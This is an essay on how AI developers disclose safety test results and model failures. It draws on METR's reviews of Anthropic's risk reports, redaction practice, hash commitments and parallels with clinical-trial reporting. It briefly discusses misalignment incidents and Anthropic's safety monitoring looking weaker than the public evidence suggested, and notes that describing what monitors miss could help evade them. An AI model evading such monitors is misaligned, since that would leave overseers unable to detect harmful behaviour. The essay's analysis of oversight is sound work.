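Anthropic has published one full transcript, with light redactions, from Mythos 5, the model whose behaviour it found most worrying. It withheld the others to protect the affected organisations, so outsiders cannot read the transcript of the Claude Opus 4.7 incident, which Anthropic said in July had the most serious impact.

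METR has an agreement to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the period in which they occurred. This access matters because an outside reviewer who sees only the developer's examples has to rely on the developer's selection. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that they based an earlier METR review solely on Anthropic's internal report.

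### All failures, the worst, or a random sample

A developer that has found 500 failures can't expect readers to study all the transcripts. It can publish them all anyway, or publish only the worst or a random sample.

| Selection rule | What readers can conclude | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| All failures | How many there were of each kind, and how severe they got | Whether the developer failed to detect others |
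| The worst | How severe the known failures got | How common or typical such cases are |
| A random sample | Roughly what share of failures is of each kind | Whether there are a few severe cases among the rest |

"The worst" needs a definition, as the two Claude incidents show. The developer should say whether it ranked failures by the damage done or by how badly the model behaved. It should also say how many failures it ranked, because the worst of 500 is much better evidence about a model's limits than the worst of five.

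A random sample can be falsely reassuring. Suppose a developer draws 20 of its failures at random and none is severe. The exact form of the rule of three gives the largest share p of severe cases that is still reasonably compatible with such a sample:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

Severe cases could therefore make up about 14% of the 500, or nearly 70. A random sample helps readers learn what ordinary failures look like, but it is a poor way to rule out rare disasters.

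The best arrangement is probably to publish the severe failures along with a random sample of the rest. Suppose a developer judges six of its 500 failures to be severe and publishes those six, plus 20 drawn at random from the other 494. Readers can then check the sorting using the random sample, which readers of Study 329's journal article did not have. If an expert reads the 20 and finds that one is severe, the best estimate is that about 25 of the 494 are severe. That estimate is very rough, with a 95% interval from about one case to more than 120, but it would be a good reason to reread all 494.

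Outsiders also need some assurance that the draw was random. The developer could number its failures, deposit the list with an outside body, and use a later public lottery result to choose from it. This would prevent the developer from redrawing until it got 20 harmless failures.

### Vivid examples and bad judgements

A reasonable objection to publishing failures in detail is that people remember stories better than rates. In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who reads about a robotaxi dragging a pedestrian may conclude that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers, regardless of the crash rates. A developer can exploit this by publishing three harmless, funny mistakes and leaving readers to assume the rest are similar.

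Hiding details doesn't help people judge safety better. While Tesla redacted its crash narratives, the public knew the number of crashes and guessed the rest. Electrek, which had criticised the redactions for months, later wrote that publishing the narratives made Tesla's safety record look better.

Each example of a failure should have a label that says how many similar failures occurred, in how many runs, and how the developer chose the example. A developer might write, "This is one of four failures of this severity in 200,000 runs, and we chose it because it did the most damage." For an ordinary failure, it might write, "We drew this at random from 312 failures in 40,000 runs." The second label tells readers that the model failed in about 0.8% of runs and that the example wasn't chosen for its shock value. Some people will still overreact, and journalists may quote a shocking transcript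 without its label. Developers can make that less likely by putting the label in the first line of the excerpt instead of in an appendix.

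## Details withheld from the public

Some failures are too dangerous to publish. If a model correctly explains how to make a virus spread more easily, publishing the transcript would help anyone trying to do so. AI developers also withhold test questions, training methods and users' data. Much of this secrecy is justified, but outsiders can't tell from a redaction alone whether it hides instructions for a weapon or an embarrassing result.

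### Four reasons for secrecy

The best reason to withhold details is the risk of misuse, which applies to dangerous questions and answers and to attacks that still work. It rarely applies to the number of questions, because an attacker learns nothing about weapons from knowing that a developer asked 2,400 questions about them. Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented safety claim that includes this number, but only a confidential panel sees the prompts. A few summary figures are sensitive, though. If a model's safeguards stopped 99% of attacks in English but only 70% in Welsh, publishing those figures would lead attackers to use Welsh. The developer could fix the gap before publishing both figures.

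Test questions can also leak into training data, because models learn from text on the web. Suppose a model scores 60% on a test of 400 questions. A successor that is no better, but has memorised the answers to a random half, will score about 80%. If the test consists of harmful requests, a leak can make the model look safer, because it may have learned to refuse those exact prompts. The developer therefore has a good reason to keep most questions private while the test is in use, but it can publish 20 harmless samples and leave them out of later scores. Once it retires the test, it can release every question that isn't dangerous.

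Trade secrets are harder to judge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information. A rival could copy a better training method and build a more powerful model sooner, so the harm might not be only commercial. But nobody can train a model from a failure count or a scoring rule. Companies can also claim trade secrecy too broadly, as Tesla did for crash narratives of the kind its competitors routinely published. The difficult cases are safety claims about the research itself. For example, to show that AI hasn't doubled the pace of its research, a developer would have to reveal how fast that research is progressing and why.

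Privacy is a reason to withhold details about users, patients and the victims of incidents. A developer can usually remove names and other identifying details and publish the rest. Counts are safe to publish unless they are so small and specific that they identify one person.

### Redactions with a stated reason

A developer should at least mark and explain each redaction. In a pilot report on whether its models might sabotage its work, Anthropic (2025) said it removed text that would either directly increase the risk of misuse or reveal business secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. The second reason requires weighing the company's interest against the public's. Anthropic made that judgment itself, but it gave METR the full text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate.

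A stated reason for a redaction lets readers see that something is missing and object if the reason is poor, but it doesn't show that the reason is true. The number of redactions doesn't help much either. METR (2026) disclosed in its review of a later sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, that it had received five passages missing from the public version, but each passage could be anything from a name to a whole chapter.

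A disclosure is more useful if it states whether the withheld information matters to its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the start that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but they don't have to guess whether important evidence was redacted.

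### What METR found in Anthropic's private reports

That statement is a simple attestation, a signed document in which an outside body confirms that it has seen withheld details and reports what it found. A good attestation specifies what the body checked. "We reviewed the results" is too vague, since it could describe a ten-minute call. If the attestation says "we recomputed the failure rate from all 2,400 scored answers", readers know what they no longer have to take on trust.

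METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative, an error nobody could have caught from the summary alone. METR also judged the sample too small and the answer options too coarse to reveal much about the risk. It still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. If METR had published only an attestation that it agreed with the conclusion, readers would not have known how weak Anthropic's evidence was.

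METR's October review was more worrying. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version, and their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. That reason may not apply to the next model, which may be more capable. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

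The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, because describing what a monitor misses could help someone get past it. But it could have told readers of the public report that the withheld examples made its monitoring look worse than the published ones did.

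Anthropic also had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they didn't change any of their conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text. That is reassuring about this review, but a developer with a veto could block others, and readers can't count blocked reviews any more than they can count the tests a developer leaves off its list.

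A third review, published in November, shows what a public report can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's private and public accounts of how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that its research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

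The factor of two matters for Anthropic's AI research threshold, so the uncertainty was about what readers wanted to know. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that models from mid-July had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Publishing "just below two, and possibly above" would have informed the public of this without giving a rival anything to copy.

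### Tamiflu and the full study reports

When several teams have the same files, they can correct each other's mistakes. A well-known example from medicine is Tamiflu, a flu drug from Roche that governments spent heavily to stockpile in the 2000s. A 2003 article pooled ten company trials and reported that Tamiflu cut hospital admissions among people with flu from 1.7% to 0.7%. Only two of the ten trials had appeared in medical journals. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, relied on the article until 2009, when the Japanese paediatrician Keiji Hayashi pointed out that reviewers couldn't check the other eight.

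Tom Jefferson and colleagues at Cochrane then spent more than three years trying to get the clinical study reports. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) gave them part of the material, and Roche released the rest in 2013. In their 2014 review, they set aside the journal articles and used the study reports of 20 Tamiflu trials with 9,623 participants. Adults who took the drug felt better after 6.3 days instead of 7. The reviewers found no reduction in hospital admissions. They distrusted the evidence that Tamiflu prevents pneumonia, because many of the trials had no strict definition of it. The drug caused nausea in about one adult in 28.

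The study reports left some disagreements unresolved. In 2015, Joanna Dobson and colleagues, whose funding came indirectly from Roche, analysed individual patients' records and found 63% fewer hospital admissions among patients with confirmed flu. Jefferson and colleagues had counted everyone who took the drug, infected or not. In 2023, a larger analysis by Hanula and colleagues found no clear reduction in admissions even among infected patients. But by then both sides were debating which patients to count, and this was a much better debate than the earlier one about whether to believe ten trials that hardly anyone had seen.

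The European Medicines Agency (EMA) began publishing clinical reports on newly assessed medicines in 2016. Companies propose redactions and justify each one, and EMA decides which to accept. In the first year it accepted only about a quarter of the redactions that companies proposed on commercial grounds, and these appeared on about 0.01% of 1.3 million pages. The agency suspended most publication in 2018 while it moved from London to Amsterdam, then restarted in 2023 with medicines containing new active substances. Anyone can register to read the reports. EMA doesn't publish individual patients' records. The EU's clinical trials regulation also requires companies to submit the study report to a public database within 30 days of a medicine's approval.

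No independent body decides what AI developers may redact from system cards, as the European Medicines Agency (EMA) does for drug companies' clinical reports. METR may comment on a redaction but can't overrule it. If AI developers are like drug companies, an independent body would reject many of their claims of commercial secrecy.

Giving approved researchers access is a compromise between publishing everything and relying on a single reviewer. Researchers apply, sign a confidentiality agreement and work with the prompts and transcripts on the developer's systems. Giving more teams access makes it more likely that one will find a mistake, but it also increases the risk of a leak. Evaluators can reduce that risk. For example, METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels and keeps the most sensitive information from most of its own staff.

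### How to commit to a secret test

A developer can also keep a test secret and still prove that the test hasn't changed. It does this with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters (64 for SHA-256, a common hash function). The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different string.

1. Before testing, the developer puts the questions, answer key, scoring rules and threshold in one file, along with a long random number.
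2. It computes the file's hash and publishes it somewhere with a reliable date that it can't edit later.
3. It runs the test and publishes the result.
4. Later, it gives the file to a checker, who computes the hash again. If the two strings match, the file is the one the developer had at the start.

The developer could cheat only by finding two different files with the same hash. This would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts by any known method, or ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

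The long random number in the file prevents guessing by creating far too many possibilities to try. If the file contained only a whole-number threshold from 0% to 100%, anyone could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.

A developer can also hash each question separately, with its own random number. A checker can then pick 50 of 400 questions at random and ask to see only those. If 40 of the 400 had wrong answer keys, the checker would have less than a 1% chance of seeing none of them. The other 350 questions would stay secret, even from the checker.

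A matching hash doesn't show that the test was any good. A developer could commit to 400 questions so easy to refuse that every model passes. The hash also doesn't show which model was tested, whether the developer reported the score correctly, or whether it had run the test in private before publishing the hash. The checker needs the model's answers to recompute the score, and access to the model to rerun the test.

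A dishonest developer could also publish hashes of five files, each with a different threshold, and later reveal only a file whose threshold the model met. To prevent this, developers should number the hashes they publish and eventually show the checker every file.

### Claims that weaken as access narrows

A developer should make weaker claims when outsiders can see less of the evidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues turn this principle into three disclosure tiers for papers at NeurIPS, the machine learning conference.

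| Tier | When it applies | Who sees the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publishing the evidence creates no serious extra risk | Everyone | A full empirical conclusion |
| Controlled | Publishing is risky, but confidential review is possible | A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is impossible | The developer | Background only, not "below the threshold" or "safe to release" |

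One invented example is a paper on a model called Frontier-7B. The paper reports that the model's refusal rate on a public set of dangerous prompts rose from 71% to 94%, which anyone can check. The panel checks the claim that the model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 private prompts. The developer also reports that 90 days of monitoring found no escalating incidents, but outsiders can't examine the monitoring, so the paper may mention this only as context.

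For controlled claims, the public gets a summary of the methods and results, the reasons for each redaction, and a statement of what the reviewers examined. The panel can also decide that the evidence isn't sensitive enough to need confidential review, which discourages authors from claiming that all their evidence is too dangerous to publish.

A real drawback is that this penalizes a developer for running the most dangerous tests, which are the hardest to share, and could tempt it to replace them with easier tests that it can publish. But the alternative is to let a developer make its strongest claims where nobody can check them. Governments already have people who can handle secret material, so claims that no outsider can check should be rare.

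Developers don't submit system cards to conferences, but they could label their claims in the same way. Readers could then see whether anyone outside the company had examined the evidence for a verdict such as "below the threshold".

### Evidence or verdicts

An attestation gives the public a verdict from someone who has seen the evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that evaluators should instead publish as much of the evidence as possible. Cotra thinks the science of how people could lose control of AI is too young for auditing. Companies' claims about this risk are mostly too vague to verify or disprove, and there is no settled method for measuring it. On this view, outside investigators should act like scientists, who produce new evidence and let others interpret it.

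Cotra gives three benefits of publishing details. Companies learn about each other's methods in enough detail to try them, which they can't easily do through private talks with competitors. Scientists outside the companies can join the debate, and they gain much less than company employees do from faster AI development. The public can also judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only "the risk is low", readers can't tell whether it is good, careless, or overly friendly to the company.

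The first benefit conflicts with companies' wish to keep trade secrets. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". This is a fair reason if the aim is to slow a dangerous race. Publishing how a company monitors its models would help rivals be safer, but publishing how it trains its models would mostly help rivals go faster. However, the best evidence about the speed of research consists largely of information about training.

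METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Readers are therefore missing evidence that might have led them to a different conclusion. As a substitute, METR published a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it couldn't.

Cotra accepts that redactions and limited time make full transparency impossible. METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code. Even so, Cotra thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the evidence about as well as its writers.

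To learn anything from an evaluator's access to a company, readers need to know what the evaluator examined, what the company refused to show and what the evaluator concluded from the rest. Companies often announce how much access an evaluator will have as if that were the evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) rejects this in its title and asks how to make the results useful now that leading companies have promised outsiders access to their operations. An evaluator could have a company laptop for a year and publish only one sentence. Access to a survey also doesn't make up for flaws in the survey, as METR found in May.

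### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

The developer usually chooses its own reviewer. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its employees. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its earlier work on Claude Opus 5.5, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, would find it harder to show that it is independent, because it has had a business partnership with Anthropic since December 2025.

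Evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to the companies they test. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, and quotes its disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to step aside from an audit. Gyges also objects when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Unlike a bank, which can't remove its supervisor, Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

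METR has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate more than once, which counts against the idea that it is captive to the company. But each time it has agreed that the risk was low. It may have agreed simply because the risk was low, but this means nobody knows how either organisation would behave if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release.

OpenAI has also chosen its own reviewers, signing agreements with METR and three other assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz considers all four good choices but points out that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

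An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters who hires the reviewer. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly selected some factories for a different system, which assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and spot-checked their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limits, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from changing who chose the auditor.

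AI developers could likewise pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the reviewers. But Gujarat had many auditors who could measure smoke. Very few organisations can evaluate a leading AI model, and most already work with the companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues would restrict their panel to unaffiliated academics and staff of national AI safety institutes, and exclude anyone who had collaborated with the developer in the past five years. That rule would make the panel more independent but exclude many of the people who know best where to look for problems.

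## Whether reporting rules improve disclosures

Independent reviewers, published hashes and numbered test lists help only if developers use them, and so far doing so has been mostly voluntary. Medical researchers and regulators have spent thirty years trying to get clinical trials reported properly, using checklists, registries and laws. Their record is the best evidence of which rules change what people publish.

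### Thirty years of CONSORT

The first CONSORT checklist appeared in 1996. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) describes the latest revision, for which 317 people rated possible changes in a three-round online survey and 30 experts discussed the results at a two-day meeting. The checklist now has 30 items, plus the diagram showing how many patients remained at each stage.

ECRIN's *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025), a summary by a European clinical research network, lists seven new items: data sharing, funding and conflicts of interest, patient and public involvement, which sites and staff could take part, how investigators assessed harms, how they handled missing data, and how they delivered the treatment. A new section on open science brings together registration, access to the protocol and analysis plan, data and code sharing, and funding.

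It is too early to measure the effect of the 2025 version of CONSORT. The broadest evidence on earlier versions is a 2012 Cochrane review by Lucy Turner, Larissa Shamseer and colleagues, which pooled 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Trial reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 measures, though only five of the differences were statistically significant. The largest was in allocation concealment, which means keeping the staff who enrol patients from knowing which group the next patient will join. In endorsing journals, 45% of reports described it adequately, compared with 22% in other journals.

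These evaluations can't show that CONSORT caused the difference. Better journals may be more likely both to endorse a checklist and to attract careful researchers, and very few of the evaluations adjusted for this. Even in endorsing journals, more than half of the reports left out a basic safeguard against bias.

Sally Hopewell and colleagues (2012) came closer to isolating the cause. They examined 955 abstracts that five leading journals published between 2006 and 2009, before and after the release of a separate CONSORT checklist for abstracts. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* and *The Lancet* enforced the new checklist. The average number of checklist items in their abstracts, out of nine, immediately rose by 1.5 and ended up 53% above what the earlier trend predicted. The *BMJ*, *JAMA* and *NEJM* did not enforce the checklist, and their abstracts showed no immediate jump. Endorsing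 a checklist seems to do little unless editors send incomplete papers back, which would also explain why COMPare found so much outcome switching in five journals that endorsed CONSORT.

### A law with few warnings and no fines

A 2007 US law requires sponsors of many drug and device trials to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of when investigators finish measuring the main outcome. Monique Anderson and colleagues (2015) identified 13,327 trials that the law probably covered and that ended between 2008 and 2012. Sponsors posted results within a year for only 13% of them.

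A regulation that took effect in 2017 clarified which trials the law covers. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had met the deadline for 41% and had posted results at some point for 64%. The clearer rule may have helped, though the two studies identified the covered trials differently. But DeVito and colleagues found no further improvement after July 2018.

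The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for failing to post a clinical trial's results. It didn't send its first formal notice of noncompliance until April 2021, and by the end of 2023 it had sent only a handful and fined nobody. According to the FDA, most sponsors that received a preliminary warning letter went on to comply. A letter costs almost nothing, so the FDA could probably have gotten far more results posted by sending more of them.

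Even weakly enforced rules may have changed the trial results available to doctors. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, when registration began, 17 of 30 trials found that the treatment worked, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. One explanation is that once investigators had registered an outcome, they could no longer switch to a more flattering one. Another is that patients in later trials already had better standard care, which left less for new treatments to improve.

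Antidepressant trials allow a more direct comparison. Of the 36 older trials that the FDA judged negative or questionable, only three were reported that way in journals. In 2022, Erick Turner and colleagues found that seven of 15 such trials were for four newer drugs. Journal articles also exaggerated the newer drugs' effect by half as much, 0.05 standard deviations instead of 0.10. This is a large improvement, although sponsors were still hiding or misreporting about half of their unfavourable trials.

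### Voluntary and compulsory reports on driverless cars

US companies report on the safety of driverless cars under a voluntary scheme and a compulsory one. About a quarter of the 35 voluntary self-assessments that NHTSA has listed are no longer online. Apple is still listed, although it gave up its car project in 2024, and Tesla isn't listed. The compulsory scheme, the Standing General Order, requires Tesla and the other companies to report crashes, and NHTSA expects reports from 67 companies each year.

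The difference in content is even greater. A company can write a self-assessment without mentioning any crashes, but the order requires a separate report on every crash it covers. Nearly everything outsiders know about Tesla's robotaxi crashes, including the role of remote operators, comes from those reports.

The compulsory reports have serious gaps, such as late filings, redactions and missing mileage, but the fixed form makes some of them easy to see. Journalists could object to Tesla's redactions because the form has a space for a narrative, which every other robotaxi company had filled in. Omissions are harder to see in a self-assessment because each company chooses its own format.

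### STREAM and the spring 2025 reports

AI developers now have a standard form too, though nobody makes them use it. The STREAM standard contains 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test relates to, the scores that would rule it in or out, and an example question |
| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
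| Elicitation | The model version, active safeguards, prompts and tools |
| Performance | Typical or best scores, the number of runs, uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How human experts did, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, expected future scores, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements |

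A scorer counts a criterion as partly satisfied if the report gives a minimum set of details, and as satisfied if it also gives most of a fuller set. If a developer withholds something sensitive, a statement from an outside body that has seen it can count instead.

McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM grades the quality of the reporting, not of the test. A developer could write 20 easy biology questions, describe them perfectly and get full marks, though readers could at least see that the questions were easy.

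Reed and colleagues scored the three spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three raters scored independently, and then all three met to settle disagreements. They also sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections. The totals below vary because some criteria apply only to certain kinds of test.

| Report and test | Criteria at least partly met | Share |
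|---|---|---|
| o3, laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3, long-form biological risk questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4, best-reported test | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best-reported tests | 5 of 19 | 26% |
| Best of all three reports on each criterion | 16 of 23 | 70% |

The last row suggests that much of the missing information was not especially hard to provide, since at least one competitor had provided something similar. Stelling and colleagues found the same pattern in twelve companies' safety policies. The policies scored between 8% and 34%, with a median of 18%, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54%.

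None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. The most important omissions were example questions, a full description of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Secrecy doesn't fully explain the missing example questions, because OpenAI had published a redacted one in 2024.

Reed and colleagues all helped write STREAM, and they accept that other people might score some criteria differently. The three reports also came out before the standard, so their scores are a baseline and can't show whether STREAM has changed anything.

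### Disclosures in 2026

Nobody seems to have published STREAM scores for a 2026 system card. The closest equivalent is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded what nine developers had disclosed by June 3. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These grades can't be compared with STREAM scores, because the experts could weigh the evidence as they liked and graded the testing as well as the reporting.

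The index includes a side-by-side summary of the cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave the number of questions in several biology tests and the number of PhD scientists who set the human baselines. OpenAI also based its verdict partly on numerical thresholds set in advance, a step towards the falsification conditions missing in 2025. But four of the nine developers gave no details of any biological testing for their flagship models, and a checklist for system cards can't help readers when a company doesn't describe its tests.

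The gaps are also wide outside language models. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, examined the public documentation of 14 image and video generators. Midjourney, Grok Imagine and several others had no card. Of the cards that existed, only those for OpenAI's two Sora models had sections on child safety. The other companies may have safeguards, but outsiders can't check them from this documentation.

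Some researchers have tried to improve disclosure by ranking companies. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, many of them about subjects other than safety tests, such as training data and energy use. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. But the researchers had also made several indicators stricter and added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without the newcomers, the average would have been:

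(13 × 40.69 − 32 − 26 − 14 − 14) / 9 ≈ 49

The newcomers therefore account for about eight points of the 17-point fall, and the stricter indicators account for an unknown part of the rest. Some of the decline reflects a real drop in disclosure. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

The 2024 edition of the index is better evidence that outside pressure can improve disclosure. The researchers asked companies to fill in a report instead of relying on what was already public. Companies revealed new information on about 17 indicators each, and the average score on unchanged indicators rose from 37 to 58. But the share of contacted companies that submitted reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Wan and colleagues suggest that the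 big developers want to avoid ranking near the bottom but have little reason to aim for the top.

The June 2026 survey by Reuel and colleagues reports the worst figures. It found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic detail about how the test was run. These details included the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. An outsider needs at least these two to rerun a test. For tests of agents, the survey also checked for the plan and limits of the evaluation. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside party had reported results for the same model and benchmark. The outside parties had recorded about 17% of the basic settings on average, and the developers had recorded none.

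The benchmarks themselves were also poorly documented, with about three of 28 fields filled in for the median benchmark. These figures probably exaggerate the problem somewhat, because Reuel and colleagues drew on databases and leaderboards, so a setting that a developer mentions only in a long PDF could count as missing. But most readers would also have trouble finding it there.

### What the law asks of AI developers

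California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. The Future of Life Institute lists the same requirements for New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027.

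A developer could arguably comply with a summary as short as "We assessed the model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. All were below our thresholds. Two outside firms took part. We followed our framework." An outsider could check almost none of this. The four requirements don't mention denominators, comparators, scoring rules or omitted tests.

SB 53 has stronger rules on redaction. A developer that redacts a document for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the stated reason was true.

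The act bans false statements, except those that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. Only California's attorney general can enforce the ban. It could encourage vagueness, because the act doesn't require figures and leaving them out is safer than risking a false one. If a developer writes that its model failed 12 of 1,000 tests when it failed 40, the error is specific enough to prove. It is much harder to show that a developer lied when it wrote that the risk was low "in our estimation".

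A developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Here too, developers can comply more easily if their promises are vague. SB 53 requires developers to summarise the results of their assessments as well as their plans, so Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) goes a little too far when it criticises the law for providing only "disclosure of intent".

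The laws may do more to bring careless companies up to the usual standard than to raise that standard. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the stricter state bills failed and that more modest ones, which mirror what the industry already does, became law. New York's law is tougher in some respects. The Paypers, a financial news site, reports that developers there will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

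The EU has gone further on both content and penalties. Developers can show that they comply with its AI Act by signing a code of practice. Under the code, their evaluations of serious risks should measure what they are meant to measure, produce results that hold outside the test, and be reproducible. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more, for breaches such as giving regulators misleading information.

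But the full reports go to the EU's AI Office, and the code requires developers to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so a developer could satisfy the regulator while telling the public very little. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher for transparency than others, mostly because they disclosed more about things like usage policies, but companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

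Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large developers starting in 2028, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that published documents alone can't justify trust, because many details are rightly confidential and need experts to interpret them. They propose four levels of assurance. The first is about the best that anyone does today, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth. The top two levels aren't feasible yet, so an Illinois audit in 2028 may still depend heavily on what the developer chooses to show.

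### Long documents that inform nobody

Critics of reporting rules object that companies will produce very long documents that meet every requirement without informing readers. System cards have grown longer. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude 4 was 120 pages, nearly three times as long as the one before it. Its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview was 244 pages, according to The Cryptonomist (2026).

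STREAM and SB 53 can't have caused the first jump, because Anthropic published the Claude 4 card before either existed. The card's best-reported biology or chemistry test fully or partly met fewer than half of the STREAM criteria, and OpenAI's much shorter o3 card did slightly better on one test.

The missing details are mostly short. The prompt count is a single number, and an example question takes a paragraph. McCaslin and colleagues offer developers a three-page reporting template. At one template per test, a card with 12 tests might need 36 pages, which could go in an appendix.

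Some of what developers publish is hard to check because outsiders lack the methods, test setups or evidence behind it. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review from a Norwegian research institute, found that some headline results depend on Anthropic's internal testing methods or on setups that the public can't use. It also found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about comparisons between models and about test questions leaking into training data. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) similarly observes that the evidence most important to a release decision can remain inside the company. When it does, outsiders can't check it, however much the company publishes about other evidence.

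Reporting rules can still lead to box-ticking, but a small experiment in medicine suggests how to reduce it. The journal *BMJ Open* requires a completed CONSORT checklist with each trial report. David Blanco and colleagues (2020) took 24 manuscripts and, for a random half, had a specialist compare the checklist with the text and ask the authors to add what was missing. After revision, those manuscripts adequately reported an average of 7.0 of ten core items, compared with 5.7 for the others. Authors had evidently been submitting checklists for papers that didn't satisfy them, and many fixed the problem when asked.

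No editor can refuse to publish an AI developer's system card. The experts on the Future of Life Institute's panel warned that the new AI laws will matter only if regulators enforce them rigorously, not as a box-ticking exercise. Medicine's experience supports this warning. A regulator could start by checking each new card against a list and writing to the developer about anything missing, as the FDA did with its warning letters.

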